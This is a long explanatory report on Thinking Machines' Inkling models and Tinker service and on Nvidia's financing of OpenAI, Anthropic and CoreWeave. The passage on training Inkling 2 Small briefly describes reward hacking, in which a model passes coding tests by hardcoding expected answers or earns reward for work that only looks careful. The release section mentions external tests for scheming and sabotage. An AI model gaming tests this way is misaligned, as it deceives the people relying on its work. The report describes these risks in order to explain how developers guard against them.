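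Apache 2.0 is a common software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying its developer. It doesn't require the developer to explain how it made the model. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found that the first model's documentation was much shorter than American labs usually provide and contained almost nothing of interest about the training data.

### Total and active parameters

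All four models are mixtures of experts, like most of the large models on Tinker. Many of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Inkling 2 Small uses 8 of 384 experts per token, or 2.1%, according to *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (박정환, 2026), a Korean developer's close reading of the model's documentation. The share of all parameters active for each token is a little higher, at 2.9%, because some parts of the model process every token.

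A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, since the next token may go to any expert. Inkling takes up about 2 terabytes in its full form and 600 gigabytes in a compressed 4-bit form, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so Inkling 2 Small does about 34 billion operations per token and Inkling about 82 billion.

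### The turn to coding

The 2026 coding updates changed the models much more than they changed Tinker. Customers could now start from a model that its developer had prepared for programming. Tinker's commands are the same whether a customer trains a coding assistant or a translator, and additions such as audio training and audit logs are not specific to code.

A coding model works inside an agent program, or harness, which lets it read files, run commands and see the results. Thinking Machines trained Inkling in several of these programs and varied the available tools at random so the model wouldn't depend on any one set. This matters for fine-tuning because companies often have their own tools.

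Thinking Machines Lab trained an early version of Inkling-Small partly with Inkling as the teacher, then gave it two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the resulting model scored higher than Inkling on reasoning and coding tests, with less than a third as many parameters. Inkling still had broader factual knowledge.

Bespoke Labs tested Inkling as a base for coding by training it to work on a single project, the font-handling library fontTools. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model improved its performance on unseen fontTools tasks by 52%, and reinforcement learning brought the total gain to 57%. Most of the gain came from learning from the stronger model's solutions, so a customer who wants the same result needs access to such a model and its developer's permission to train on the output.

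### Training Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines trained the second generation with reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, according to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The tasks ran in several agent programs and used several ways of shortening the record of a job, because the record can grow too long for the model to read at once.

The main change was in the scoring. Coding tasks usually come with automatic tests, and a model earns a reward when its code passes them. A model trained on tests alone can learn to cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. For many tasks, Thinking Machines added an AI agent as a grader, which judged how the model had approached the problem as well as whether the code passed. The company reports that Inkling 2 Small follows instructions better than Inkling, considers its changes more carefully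 and checks its work without being told to. But a grader can also be wrong, and training may then reward work that only looks careful. Perhaps partly for that reason, the company also tried early versions on users of OpenCode, a coding agent, under the name Fledge-Alpha.

The training, described in the announcement as "a large, unified RL run", reportedly took 2,048 GPUs nine days, or 442,368 GPU-hours. That would cost about $1.6 million at $3.57 per GPU-hour, SemiAnalysis' estimate of what a Vera Rubin GPU costs its owner. The gigawatt of capacity that Thinking Machines plans to deploy with Nvidia would include at least 196,000 GPUs, enough to supply the same number of GPU-hours in less than two and a half hours.

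Inkling's original training was larger, at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round figure for recent chips, that is about three million GPU-hours, which the gigawatt could supply in about 16 hours. Labs also use a great deal of computing for failed experiments, synthetic data and customers' jobs, but Thinking Machines would still have to train far larger models than these to keep a gigawatt in use.

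### How good the second generation is

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results from many tests into an Intelligence Index. Its *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives Inkling 2 Small a score of 31, up from 13 for Inkling-Small. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. In July, The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reported scores of 40 for Inkling-Small and 41 for Inkling, but those aren't comparable because they come from an earlier, easier version of the index.

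With a score of 31 on the index, Inkling 2 Small was set to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, costs nearly the same to run, with 16 billion active parameters to Inkling 2 Small's 17 billion. DeepSeek's model scores slightly higher on the index, at 32.6 to 30.6 before rounding, and does better on four of the five coding and research tests below, which are from Thinking Machines' own announcement.

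| Test | Inkling 2 Small | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.4% | 28.5% | 14.2% | 17.3% | 7.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.1% | 77.0% | 63.4% | 68.5% | 60.0% |
| Vibe Code Bench 1.1 | 81.6% | 87.7% | 30.8% | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| PostTrainBench 1.2 | 31.9% | 30.5% | 36.8% | 31.5% | Not given |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 4.8% | 8.1% | 1.9% |

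Meta's Muse Spark Open is the only other American model in the table, and Inkling 2 Small beats it on every test where both have scores.

FrontierCode is the most demanding test of ordinary programming in the table. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explains that maintainers of open-source projects wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change to their code, and that a solution gets zero if it fails an essential criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 45.5%. Artificial Analysis also measured 25% for Inkling 2 Small, which confirms the company's figure. Inkling-Small had scored 5%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its medium setting scored 11%.

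Inkling 2 Small's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, is much weaker. Artificial Analysis measured 13% for Inkling 2 Small and 30% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the same medium setting. GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both score about 42%, according to Cognition. 박정환 compared the announcement with the model card and found that Thinking Machines left this test out of the announcement but included it in the model card's longer table. A company that wants an agent to run its servers would do better with one of the Chinese models, or would have to train Inkling much further.

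One of Inkling 2 Small's better results is in writing fast programs for GPUs. On PMPP-Hard, a set of 69 such tasks with a ten-hour limit, it solved an average of 54.25, compared with 55.25 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The new model also produces about 150,000 tokens per task on the index, four times as many as Inkling-Small and nearly five times as many as Claude Sonnet 5.5. A task still costs only $1.18 because Tinker's token prices are so low. That compares with $0.20 for Inkling-Small, $10.02 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and $7.77 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has the same index score as the new model. Output costs $1 per million tokens, so it accounts for just 15 cents of the $1.18. The rest presumably pays for input, since an agent sends much of its earlier work back to the model at every step.

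### Cognition's coding model

Cognition, the maker of Devin, built SWE-2 Flash on Inkling-Small and released it on 4 November, the day before Inkling 2 Small came out. According to *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), the company first trained Inkling-Small further on a few trillion tokens of code, scientific articles and other text, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning. The model's score rose from 0.9% to 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 3.2% to 24.0% on FrontierCode 2.0.

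An outside company brought the older and smaller model past Inkling 2 Small on Terminal-Bench and nearly level with it on FrontierCode, but it was further behind on DeepSWE, at 60.1%. The comparison is rough because different companies ran the tests, and Cognition also created FrontierCode. The result is still the best evidence that Inkling works as a base for customisation, as Thinking Machines had advertised.

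It is much weaker evidence that Inkling makes money. Cognition's announcement doesn't mention Tinker, and Tinker would have been a poor choice for the first stage because it uses LoRA, which falls behind full fine-tuning when a model has to learn from trillions of tokens. Cognition most likely downloaded the weights and trained them on other machines, in which case it owed Thinking Machines nothing. The lost sale may not have been large, because at Tinker's price for training Inkling 2 Small, each trillion tokens would have brought in $1.5 million.

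Cognition still prefers a Chinese base for its larger model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published on 24 November, says the company trained this model on Kimi K3. The model scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, far above either company's smaller model. Thinking Machines has no second-generation model of that size yet, although it has said that others will follow.

### How free weights could bring in paying customers

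Thinking Machines gives away models that cost millions of dollars to train because it hopes users will pay to adapt and run them. Inkling's memory requirement makes this more likely, since few companies can spare 600 gigabytes of GPU memory for it, let alone 2 terabytes, and Tinker offers the same model at a per-token price. Customers who train an Inkling model can also keep paying Thinking Machines to run it.

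However, any cloud company can host the same weights without paying for the research behind them. Thinking Machines' advantages are early access to each new model and knowledge of how best to train it, but neither lasts long if the company publishes the weights within a week and describes its methods publicly.

Inkling 2 Mini is even harder to charge for, because it needs only about 20 gigabytes of memory and runs on a good laptop. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) shows a flight simulator that the model built on a MacBook without an internet connection. The model is small partly because most of its weights are stored in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format. Using fewer bits also speeds up training, but rounding errors accumulate, a problem that Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* examines. Some of Mini's users will presumably try a larger Inkling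 on Tinker later.

Nvidia has less to lose than Thinking Machines when a developer downloads Inkling and trains it elsewhere, because the developer will probably still use Nvidia's chips. This helps to explain Nvidia's interest in other open-weight developers such as Reflection AI.

### Releasing the weights in stages

A developer can't recall weights once it has published them. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* therefore proposes widening access step by step, as evidence about a model's risks comes in. Hosted fine-tuning on a service like Tinker is a middle step, because the company can still monitor what customers do and cut off anyone who misuses the model.

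Before releasing the first two models, Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Since anyone can train the refusals out of an open model, the company also made versions that complied with harmful requests and tested those. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of the open models already available.

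Thinking Machines added the middle step with Inkling 2 Small. At first the model was available only on Tinker, and customers couldn't download what they had trained. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished their work. Other platforms now offer the model, which suggests that the release went ahead. A week is long enough to complete tests already under way, but too short to learn much from how customers use a model. The delay also made Tinker briefly the only platform with the company's best model, which served its business plan as well as its safety policy.

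SWE-2 Flash shows how much the tests on Inkling-Small could miss. Thinking Machines had removed the model's refusals and found no new ability to help with cyberattacks. Cognition deliberately trained the model for security work and tripled its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, from 11.3% to 34.8%. Cognition then decided not to publish the weights for now and plans to share them with trusted partners.

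The release of Inkling-Small still looks defensible by Thinking Machines' own standard, because GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, already scores 36.0% on the same test. But that standard compares each new model with what others have released, so it allows more capable models to be released as open models improve, whether or not defences against cyberattacks improve. The company accepts that defences matter too, but has not yet published how it would measure them or what result would make it withhold a model.

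## Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic

Nvidia has promised far larger sums to OpenAI and Anthropic than to Thinking Machines. Its first plan for OpenAI, in September 2025, was to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. In 2026 Nvidia bought ordinary stakes in both companies instead. It also gave OpenAI a guarantee that is more like the 2025 plan than the share purchase is.

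### The letter of intent with OpenAI

On 22 September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent, a mostly non-binding outline of a deal they hoped to make. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, starting with a gigawatt of Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as the systems came into service. The quarterly highlights in Nvidia's results that November included the 10-gigawatt partnership but not the investment.

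CNBC reported that Nvidia planned to pay in ten instalments of $10 billion. The first would follow the signing of a final contract and value OpenAI at $500 billion. Nvidia would pay the others as new capacity came into service, at whatever OpenAI was worth by then. At the prices estimated earlier for Vera Rubin, the money for each later instalment would have moved in this order:

1. OpenAI, or a cloud company that rents computing to it, raises about $57 billion for the data centre and its equipment.
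2. It pays Nvidia up to $40 billion of that.
3. The gigawatt goes into service.
4. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion and receives OpenAI shares.

Nvidia would therefore have invested about a quarter of its revenue from OpenAI back into the company. OpenAI would have needed other funding for the remaining three quarters, and for the buildings and power supply. It would have received the first $10 billion before it built anything, but that was less than a fifth of the cost of one gigawatt of capacity. Each later instalment would have come too late to pay for the gigawatt that triggered it.

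### How payment on installation differs from a share purchase

In an ordinary share purchase, the investor pays when the deal closes, and the company can spend the money on whatever it likes, including salaries or a competitor's chips. If the company later cancels its data centres, the investor still owns the shares but can't demand its money back.

Investing in stages, as equipment is installed, protects Nvidia if a customer stops building. If OpenAI had stopped after three of the ten gigawatts, Nvidia would have paid $30 billion to $40 billion for shares, including the first instalment, and sold up to $120 billion of equipment. If Nvidia had bought $100 billion of shares at the start, it would have had the same sales but at least $60 billion more at risk in a customer that had stopped growing.

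An investor that pays everything at once buys all its shares at one price and takes all of the later gain or loss. Under the instalment plan CNBC described, the price would have depended on OpenAI's valuation at the time, so $10 billion would have bought about 2% of the company at a valuation of $500 billion but only 0.8% at $1.25 trillion. Nvidia would have given up much of the gain from investing early in exchange for a smaller loss if OpenAI failed.

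The trigger also gives the customer a reason to choose the supplier's chips, since OpenAI would have received $10 billion from Nvidia for another gigawatt of Nvidia systems and nothing for a gigawatt of AMD systems. But OpenAI would have given up shares for the money, so if it could have sold the same shares to somebody else at the same price, it would have lost little by choosing AMD. The incentive is strong only when the customer can't easily raise money elsewhere, or when the supplier pays more than the shares are worth.

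AMD offered OpenAI a much clearer discount in October 2025. OpenAI agreed to deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and received warrants that let it buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. It earns the warrants in stages as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. At $200 a share, roughly the price just after the announcement, all 160 million shares would be worth $32 billion, or about $5.3 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI gives AMD no shares in return.

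### Why the $100 billion plan fell away

Nvidia and OpenAI never signed the final contract. Nvidia warned its shareholders in November 2025 that it might not reach one. In late January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had stalled, and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had privately stressed that the $100 billion was not binding and complained that OpenAI's business lacked discipline. Huang called the idea that he was unhappy with OpenAI nonsense, but he told reporters that Nvidia's investment in OpenAI's next round would be nothing like $100 billion.

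At an investor conference in March, he gave a different reason, saying that an investment of $100 billion was probably no longer possible because OpenAI was going to list its shares. That can't be the whole explanation, because a listing doesn't stop a supplier from buying shares. In November, Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside that company's listing. OpenAI also hasn't listed yet, and plans to do so sometime in 2027, according to Deutscher.

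Timing was probably part of the reason. OpenAI needed money early in 2026, but apart from the first instalment, the plan would have paid nothing until OpenAI had a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems working. Nvidia only began shipping those systems in August. A share purchase got money to OpenAI sooner. It also let Nvidia commit a smaller sum, which would have appealed to the company if the Journal's account of Huang's doubts was right.

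### The $30 billion investment of 2026

OpenAI announced the replacement on 27 February 2026. Nvidia would invest $30 billion in a new round at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, alongside $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. The round reached $122 billion by the end of March, which gives a post-money valuation of $852 billion. At that valuation, Nvidia's $30 billion buys about 3.5% of the company.

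In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would use three gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for running models and two gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems for training. It published no price for this capacity and no penalty for taking less. Five gigawatts would bring Nvidia up to $200 billion in sales, so its $30 billion investment would equal about 15% of that amount, compared with 25% under the letter of intent. The $2.5 billion under discussion with Thinking Machines would equal about 6% of sales from the gigawatt that company plans. No known term makes the $30 billion depend on installing the systems.

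Nvidia does not seem to have paid its $30 billion investment in OpenAI all at once. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, which covers both the announcement and the end of the round, Nvidia put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds. Even if all of that went to OpenAI, $11.4 billion was still unpaid. At the end of the quarter, Nvidia had promised a further $27 billion of investments, which it expected to make by the end of its fiscal year in January 2027, "subject to certain contingencies". Nvidia does not break that figure down by company, but some of it was presumably for OpenAI.

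This investment would repeat the 2025 plan only if the later instalments depended on installing new gigawatts of computing capacity. If Nvidia simply pays on three fixed dates, the deal is an ordinary share purchase with delayed payment. The contingencies could include a condition tied to capacity, but more routine conditions, such as regulatory approval, are at least as likely.

OpenAI was raising money again by November. Investors wired $11 billion on 6 November and could add up to $9 billion in the following weeks, Deutscher wrote, citing Bloomberg. Bloomberg's sources didn't name the investors, so it isn't known whether Nvidia was one of them. The 3.5% stake that Nvidia agreed to buy in the spring has gained value so far. At the round's valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would be worth about $44 billion, or somewhat less if OpenAI has issued more shares since.

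OpenAI mostly pays for Nvidia chips indirectly, by renting them from cloud companies. In its report for the April quarter, Nvidia estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in exactly those words. The cloud companies buy the chips upfront, so Nvidia has usually received its money long before OpenAI finishes paying rent.

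### The Ohio guarantee

In August 2026 Nvidia again tied its support for OpenAI to new capacity, this time with a guarantee instead of cash. SB Energy, a developer of power and data-centre projects, is building a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of it for 20 years. Nvidia has promised to cover parts of the rent and power payments, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI defaults.

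SB Energy will build the site in nine phases, the first of which Nvidia expects to be ready in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally begins when that phase's lease starts, then shrinks over the 20 years. It ends early in some cases, including if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. In return for the guarantee, the campus will use only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts there.

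| | Letter of intent, 2025 | Share purchase, 2026 | Ohio guarantee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's maximum | $100 billion | $30 billion | $105 billion |
| Capacity | 10 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts, announced together with it | 4.25 gigawatts |
| When Nvidia pays | First $10 billion after signing, the rest as capacity comes into service | At closing or in instalments | If OpenAI defaults |
| What Nvidia receives | Shares | Shares | A site reserved almost entirely for its systems |
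| Status | Never became a contract | Under way or complete | Signed, not yet in force |

Under the letter of intent, Nvidia would have paid $42.5 billion in cash for 4.25 gigawatts and received shares in return. In Ohio, it pays nothing as long as OpenAI pays its rent, and it could sell up to $170 billion of equipment. But it gets no shares, so it doesn't gain if OpenAI becomes much more valuable, and it would have to pay when its OpenAI shares would be worth least. Its maximum loss is more than three times the share purchase.

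OpenAI needs the guarantee because of how much it has promised to spend. Deutscher cites a July report by The Information that OpenAI's chip and data-centre commitments came to more than $665 billion. That is about 13 times OpenAI's net annualised revenue at the end of September, which was $50 billion. Nvidia told its shareholders that AI developers currently can't borrow on the terms available to the safest companies.

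Nvidia may become choosier about such promises. By November Colette Kress, previously its chief financial officer, had replaced Huang as interim chief executive. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that Kress told analysts it took "a lot of work" to decide whether financing a customer's data centre was the right kind of investment. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, expects her to continue Huang's approach with slightly more caution.

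### OpenAI's other chips

OpenAI has also agreed to use chips from other suppliers. In October 2025, soon after the letter of intent with Nvidia, it announced the deal for six gigawatts of AMD chips and another for ten gigawatts of chips that it would design with Broadcom. Amazon's investment in February 2026 came with a commitment by OpenAI to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. These deals total about 18 gigawatts, compared with ten in Nvidia's original plan and five in the revised one.

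Most of OpenAI's computing probably still runs on Nvidia chips, despite the capacity it has announced with Nvidia's rivals. The first AMD systems were due only in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI and Broadcom presented their first chip, which is for running finished models, in June. The rivals' share should rise over the next few years, and faster if OpenAI's own chip proves cheaper for serving its hundreds of millions of users. The Ohio guarantee gives Nvidia some protection against that because, unlike a share purchase, it reserves a large site for Nvidia's systems for up to 20 years.

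### The Azure deal with Anthropic

On 18 November 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia announced an agreement under which Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing, running on Nvidia chips, from Microsoft's Azure cloud. It planned to use up to a gigawatt of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia said in its results that Anthropic would run and scale on Nvidia's infrastructure for the first time.

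The money returns to Nvidia less directly than in the OpenAI letter. Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia and puts them in its data centres. Anthropic rents them from Microsoft and pays over several years, partly with money from investors, who include Microsoft and Nvidia. If Anthropic stopped paying, Microsoft would be left with idle chips, while Nvidia would keep the money from the sale and lose only the value of its Anthropic shares. In Ohio, by contrast, Nvidia has accepted much of the risk that the tenant won't pay.

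Even if Anthropic had spent all of Nvidia's and Microsoft's money on Azure, it would have covered only half of the $30 billion it had committed to spend there. The commitment has since grown, and Anthropic now owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's reading of the company's final prospectus. Nvidia's $10 billion would pay about a fifth of that.

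Nvidia wrote in its November 2025 quarterly report, which the newsletter quotes, that its investment in Anthropic depended on "certain closing conditions". Nvidia didn't list those conditions, and nothing public links the payments to the number of chips Anthropic uses. *Adding it Up*, an earlier issue of the newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), found that no other Nvidia filing names Anthropic. Nvidia's filings therefore don't show how much of the pledge it had paid at any given date.

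Nvidia paid at least some of its investment in Anthropic early in 2026. Anthropic said its February round, which raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, included part of the investments that Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced. The same month, Nvidia listed the investment and partnership among its quarterly highlights.

### The purchase alongside Anthropic's public offering

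Reuters reported in September 2026 that Nvidia might buy more of Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026) carries the original report. Two people told Reuters that Anthropic was in talks to bring in Nvidia as an anchor investor, meaning Nvidia would commit to buy a set part of the offering before Anthropic marketed it widely. Only one of them gave the figure of up to $10 billion. Anthropic declined to comment, and Nvidia did not immediately respond.

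The single source was right about the amount, $10 billion. On 10 November Anthropic filed papers naming Nvidia as one of seven companies that would together buy $26 billion of its shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering, at the public offering price. Anthropic set that price at $83 on 18 November, and its shares began trading the next day. At that price, Nvidia's investment bought 120,481,927 shares, or 0.91% of those outstanding. The stake would fall to about 0.66% if Anthropic also issued all the shares it has promised to employees, noteholders and others.

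Nvidia almost certainly completed the purchase. The placement was to close immediately after the public offering, and Anthropic's final prospectus stated that its shareholders had already approved it. But neither company is known to have announced the closing, so the evidence is a signed agreement whose main published conditions were met.

| Buyer | Amount | What it contributes to Anthropic's computing |
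|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Cloud services and its own AI chips, called TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | GPUs, mostly through cloud companies |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | GPUs |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Leased AI chips |
| Micron | $1 billion | Memory for AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Azure |
| TSMC Partners | $500 million | Chip manufacturing, through its parent, TSMC |

Nvidia's payment depended on the public offering, not on any installation of chips. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Nvidia's Class N shares as identical to the ones the public bought, except that they carry only the votes required by law and generally turn into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Nvidia therefore gained no formal say in which chips Anthropic chooses.

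It is less clear whether this was new money or the money pledged in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors links the two because both are for $10 billion, but says the link is its own inference. That reading fits what Huang said in March, that Nvidia's $10 billion investment in Anthropic would probably be its last before Anthropic went public.

On balance, the evidence suggests that at least part of the November purchase was new investment rather than payment of the earlier pledge. Anthropic had already counted part of the pledge in its February round, so less than $10 billion of it can have remained. The prospectus also says that Google was using an existing option and that AMD was meeting part of an earlier commitment, but the newsletter quotes no such explanation for Nvidia. Reuters wrote of a deepening relationship and mentioned the earlier pledge separately. If part of the purchase was new, Nvidia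 has put more than $10 billion into Anthropic, and perhaps as much as $20 billion if it had already paid the whole pledge by then.

The size of Nvidia's stake depended heavily on when it paid. At February's valuation, $10 billion would have bought about 2.6% of Anthropic, almost three times as much as in November. Microsoft and Nvidia were sensible to promise "up to" a sum when investing in a company with uncertain prospects, but any part of the pledge that Nvidia left unpaid until the listing bought a smaller share of the company than it would have earlier.

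### Anthropic's other suppliers

Nvidia is a much less dominant supplier to Anthropic than to Thinking Machines. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's, and told investors it can send work to whichever hardware offers the best price and performance, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). In April it planned to use more than a million Trainium2 chips. It has agreed with Google and Broadcom to add several gigawatts of TPU capacity.

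No exact split by chip is public, but Anthropic's spending commitments give a rough idea. Its computing commitments total $895.4 billion, or about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, based on figures in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The Azure commitment is about 5% of that total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported a commitment of at least $110 billion to Amazon's cloud through April 2036, which is about 12%. Anthropic will also pay Broadcom about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or 14%, presumably mostly for TPUs, which Broadcom helps Google design.

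These percentages probably understate Nvidia's share. Amazon's cloud offers Nvidia chips as well as Trainium, and Anthropic also rents from other companies that use Nvidia's systems, such as Lambda, with which it signed a $35 billion contract. In September, Reuters described Anthropic as relying heavily on Nvidia GPUs. Still, Anthropic has promised Amazon and Broadcom alone about five times as much as it has promised Microsoft, so rival chips will clearly do a large share of its work.

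Amazon and Google also own far more of the company than Nvidia does. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, and Amazon has notes that can convert into many more shares. Nvidia's purchase gave it no advantage over them as an investor, but it may have kept Nvidia from being the only major chip supplier that took no part in the offering.

Some of these rivals finance Anthropic in ways that depend much more on its purchases or results. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cover about a third of its $125.2 billion in chip rent with $42 billion of notes, which are in effect IOUs to Broadcom. The 9% annual interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so a note left for five years would grow by 54%. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

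Broadcom's notes are the clearest case here of a supplier lending a customer the money to use its chips. Anthropic can spend Nvidia's $10 billion on Azure, Trainium or salaries, but it can use the money from the notes only for Broadcom's chips, and has to repay it with interest. If Anthropic does well, Broadcom shares in the gain only through its $1 billion of stock. Nvidia shares in the gain through its own investment, but has to keep winning Anthropic's chip orders on price and performance.

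## Nvidia's support for CoreWeave

AI developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies that specialise in AI, which investors call neoclouds. One of them, CoreWeave, borrows money to buy Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres and rents them out, mostly for years at a time. The rent has to cover electricity, staff, interest and loan repayments before the chips go out of date. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, owns part of the company, buys cloud services from it and has promised to pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell.

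### Why CoreWeave depends on its supplier

CoreWeave wrote in its annual report for 2025 that all its GPUs were Nvidia's because its customer contracts required it (quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*). If Nvidia raised its prices, CoreWeave couldn't switch to AMD without its customers' agreement. An AI developer such as Anthropic can move work between different makers' chips because its users rarely know which chips produced an answer, whereas CoreWeave's customers rent the chips themselves.

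The annual report also shows that the largest supplier's share of CoreWeave's purchases fell from 57% in 2023 to 23% in 2025. CoreWeave buys chips inside servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, and the share fell because it had spread its orders over more server makers. The chips still came from Nvidia, so the drop doesn't show that CoreWeave became less dependent on Nvidia.

Nvidia also affects the value of the chips CoreWeave already owns, since each new generation makes the older ones less attractive. When a developer's rental contract ends, it can move to newer chips, but CoreWeave still has to repay the loan on the old ones. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that CoreWeave had $46.7 billion of property and equipment in August 2026, mostly GPUs, and that some investors feared these would quickly lose value. That hasn't happened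 yet. Intrator said older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, which fits the shortage that Nvidia and Modal have described.

### Shares, cloud services and the 2025 guarantee

Nvidia first invested $100 million in CoreWeave in 2023, according to techdatorom (2026), a weak source that gets the date of a later deal wrong. By mid-2025, Nvidia held 24.3 million shares worth about $3.96 billion, according to a CoinDesk article reposted by cryptonewz (2025).

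In January 2026 Nvidia bought another 22,935,780 shares directly from CoreWeave, Fintool reported. CoreWeave (2026) announced the $2 billion purchase, at $87.20 a share, on 26 January, along with plans to build more than five gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and to adopt Nvidia's processors and storage systems. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) called it the latest example of circular financing. A CoreWeave spokesperson told Reuters that the money would go on research, staff and other data-centre costs rather than Nvidia hardware, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in CoreWeave to Speed AI Data-Center Expansion*. This doesn't really answer the criticism, because using Nvidia's $2 billion for those costs frees $2 billion of CoreWeave's other money for chips.

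Nvidia's stake was about 9% after that purchase, according to techdatorom, and close to 13% in August, according to Gerut. Nvidia may have bought more shares in between, or the two figures may be based on different shares, since CoreWeave has more than one class.

Nvidia buys cloud services from CoreWeave under an agreement dating from April 2023. In September 2025 it placed a new order under that agreement with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave hasn't sold to other customers until 13 April 2032, Varghese (2025) reported for Reuters. Spread evenly over that time, $6.3 billion comes to about $950 million a year.

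CoreWeave sells capacity to its own customers first, and Nvidia gets access to the rest, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. CoreWeave told analysts in late 2025 that it can interrupt Nvidia's use and resell the capacity, as summarised in StatementDog's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. For this reason, it excludes most of Nvidia's order from its contracted future revenue.

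Nvidia, however, said the deal guarantees that computing will be in place when needed, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). But in a shortage CoreWeave can sell the capacity to others, so Nvidia would get the least computing when it was hardest to find elsewhere. The agreement therefore protects CoreWeave much more than it secures computing for Nvidia.

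Nvidia's guarantee applies only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity and meets service requirements, Converge Digest reported, so it doesn't cover a data centre that opens late. Nvidia can also end the agreement if CoreWeave enters insolvency proceedings and doesn't resolve them within 90 days. CoreWeave's lenders therefore can't count on the guarantee after a bankruptcy, although it makes bankruptcy less likely.

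Nvidia's total commitments to rent computing from cloud companies rose from $12.6 billion to $26 billion in the quarter of the CoreWeave order, according to its results, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Nvidia said the computing was for its own research and for DGX Cloud, a service it sells. If the total includes the whole CoreWeave order, the order accounts for just under half of the increase.

### How a capacity guarantee works

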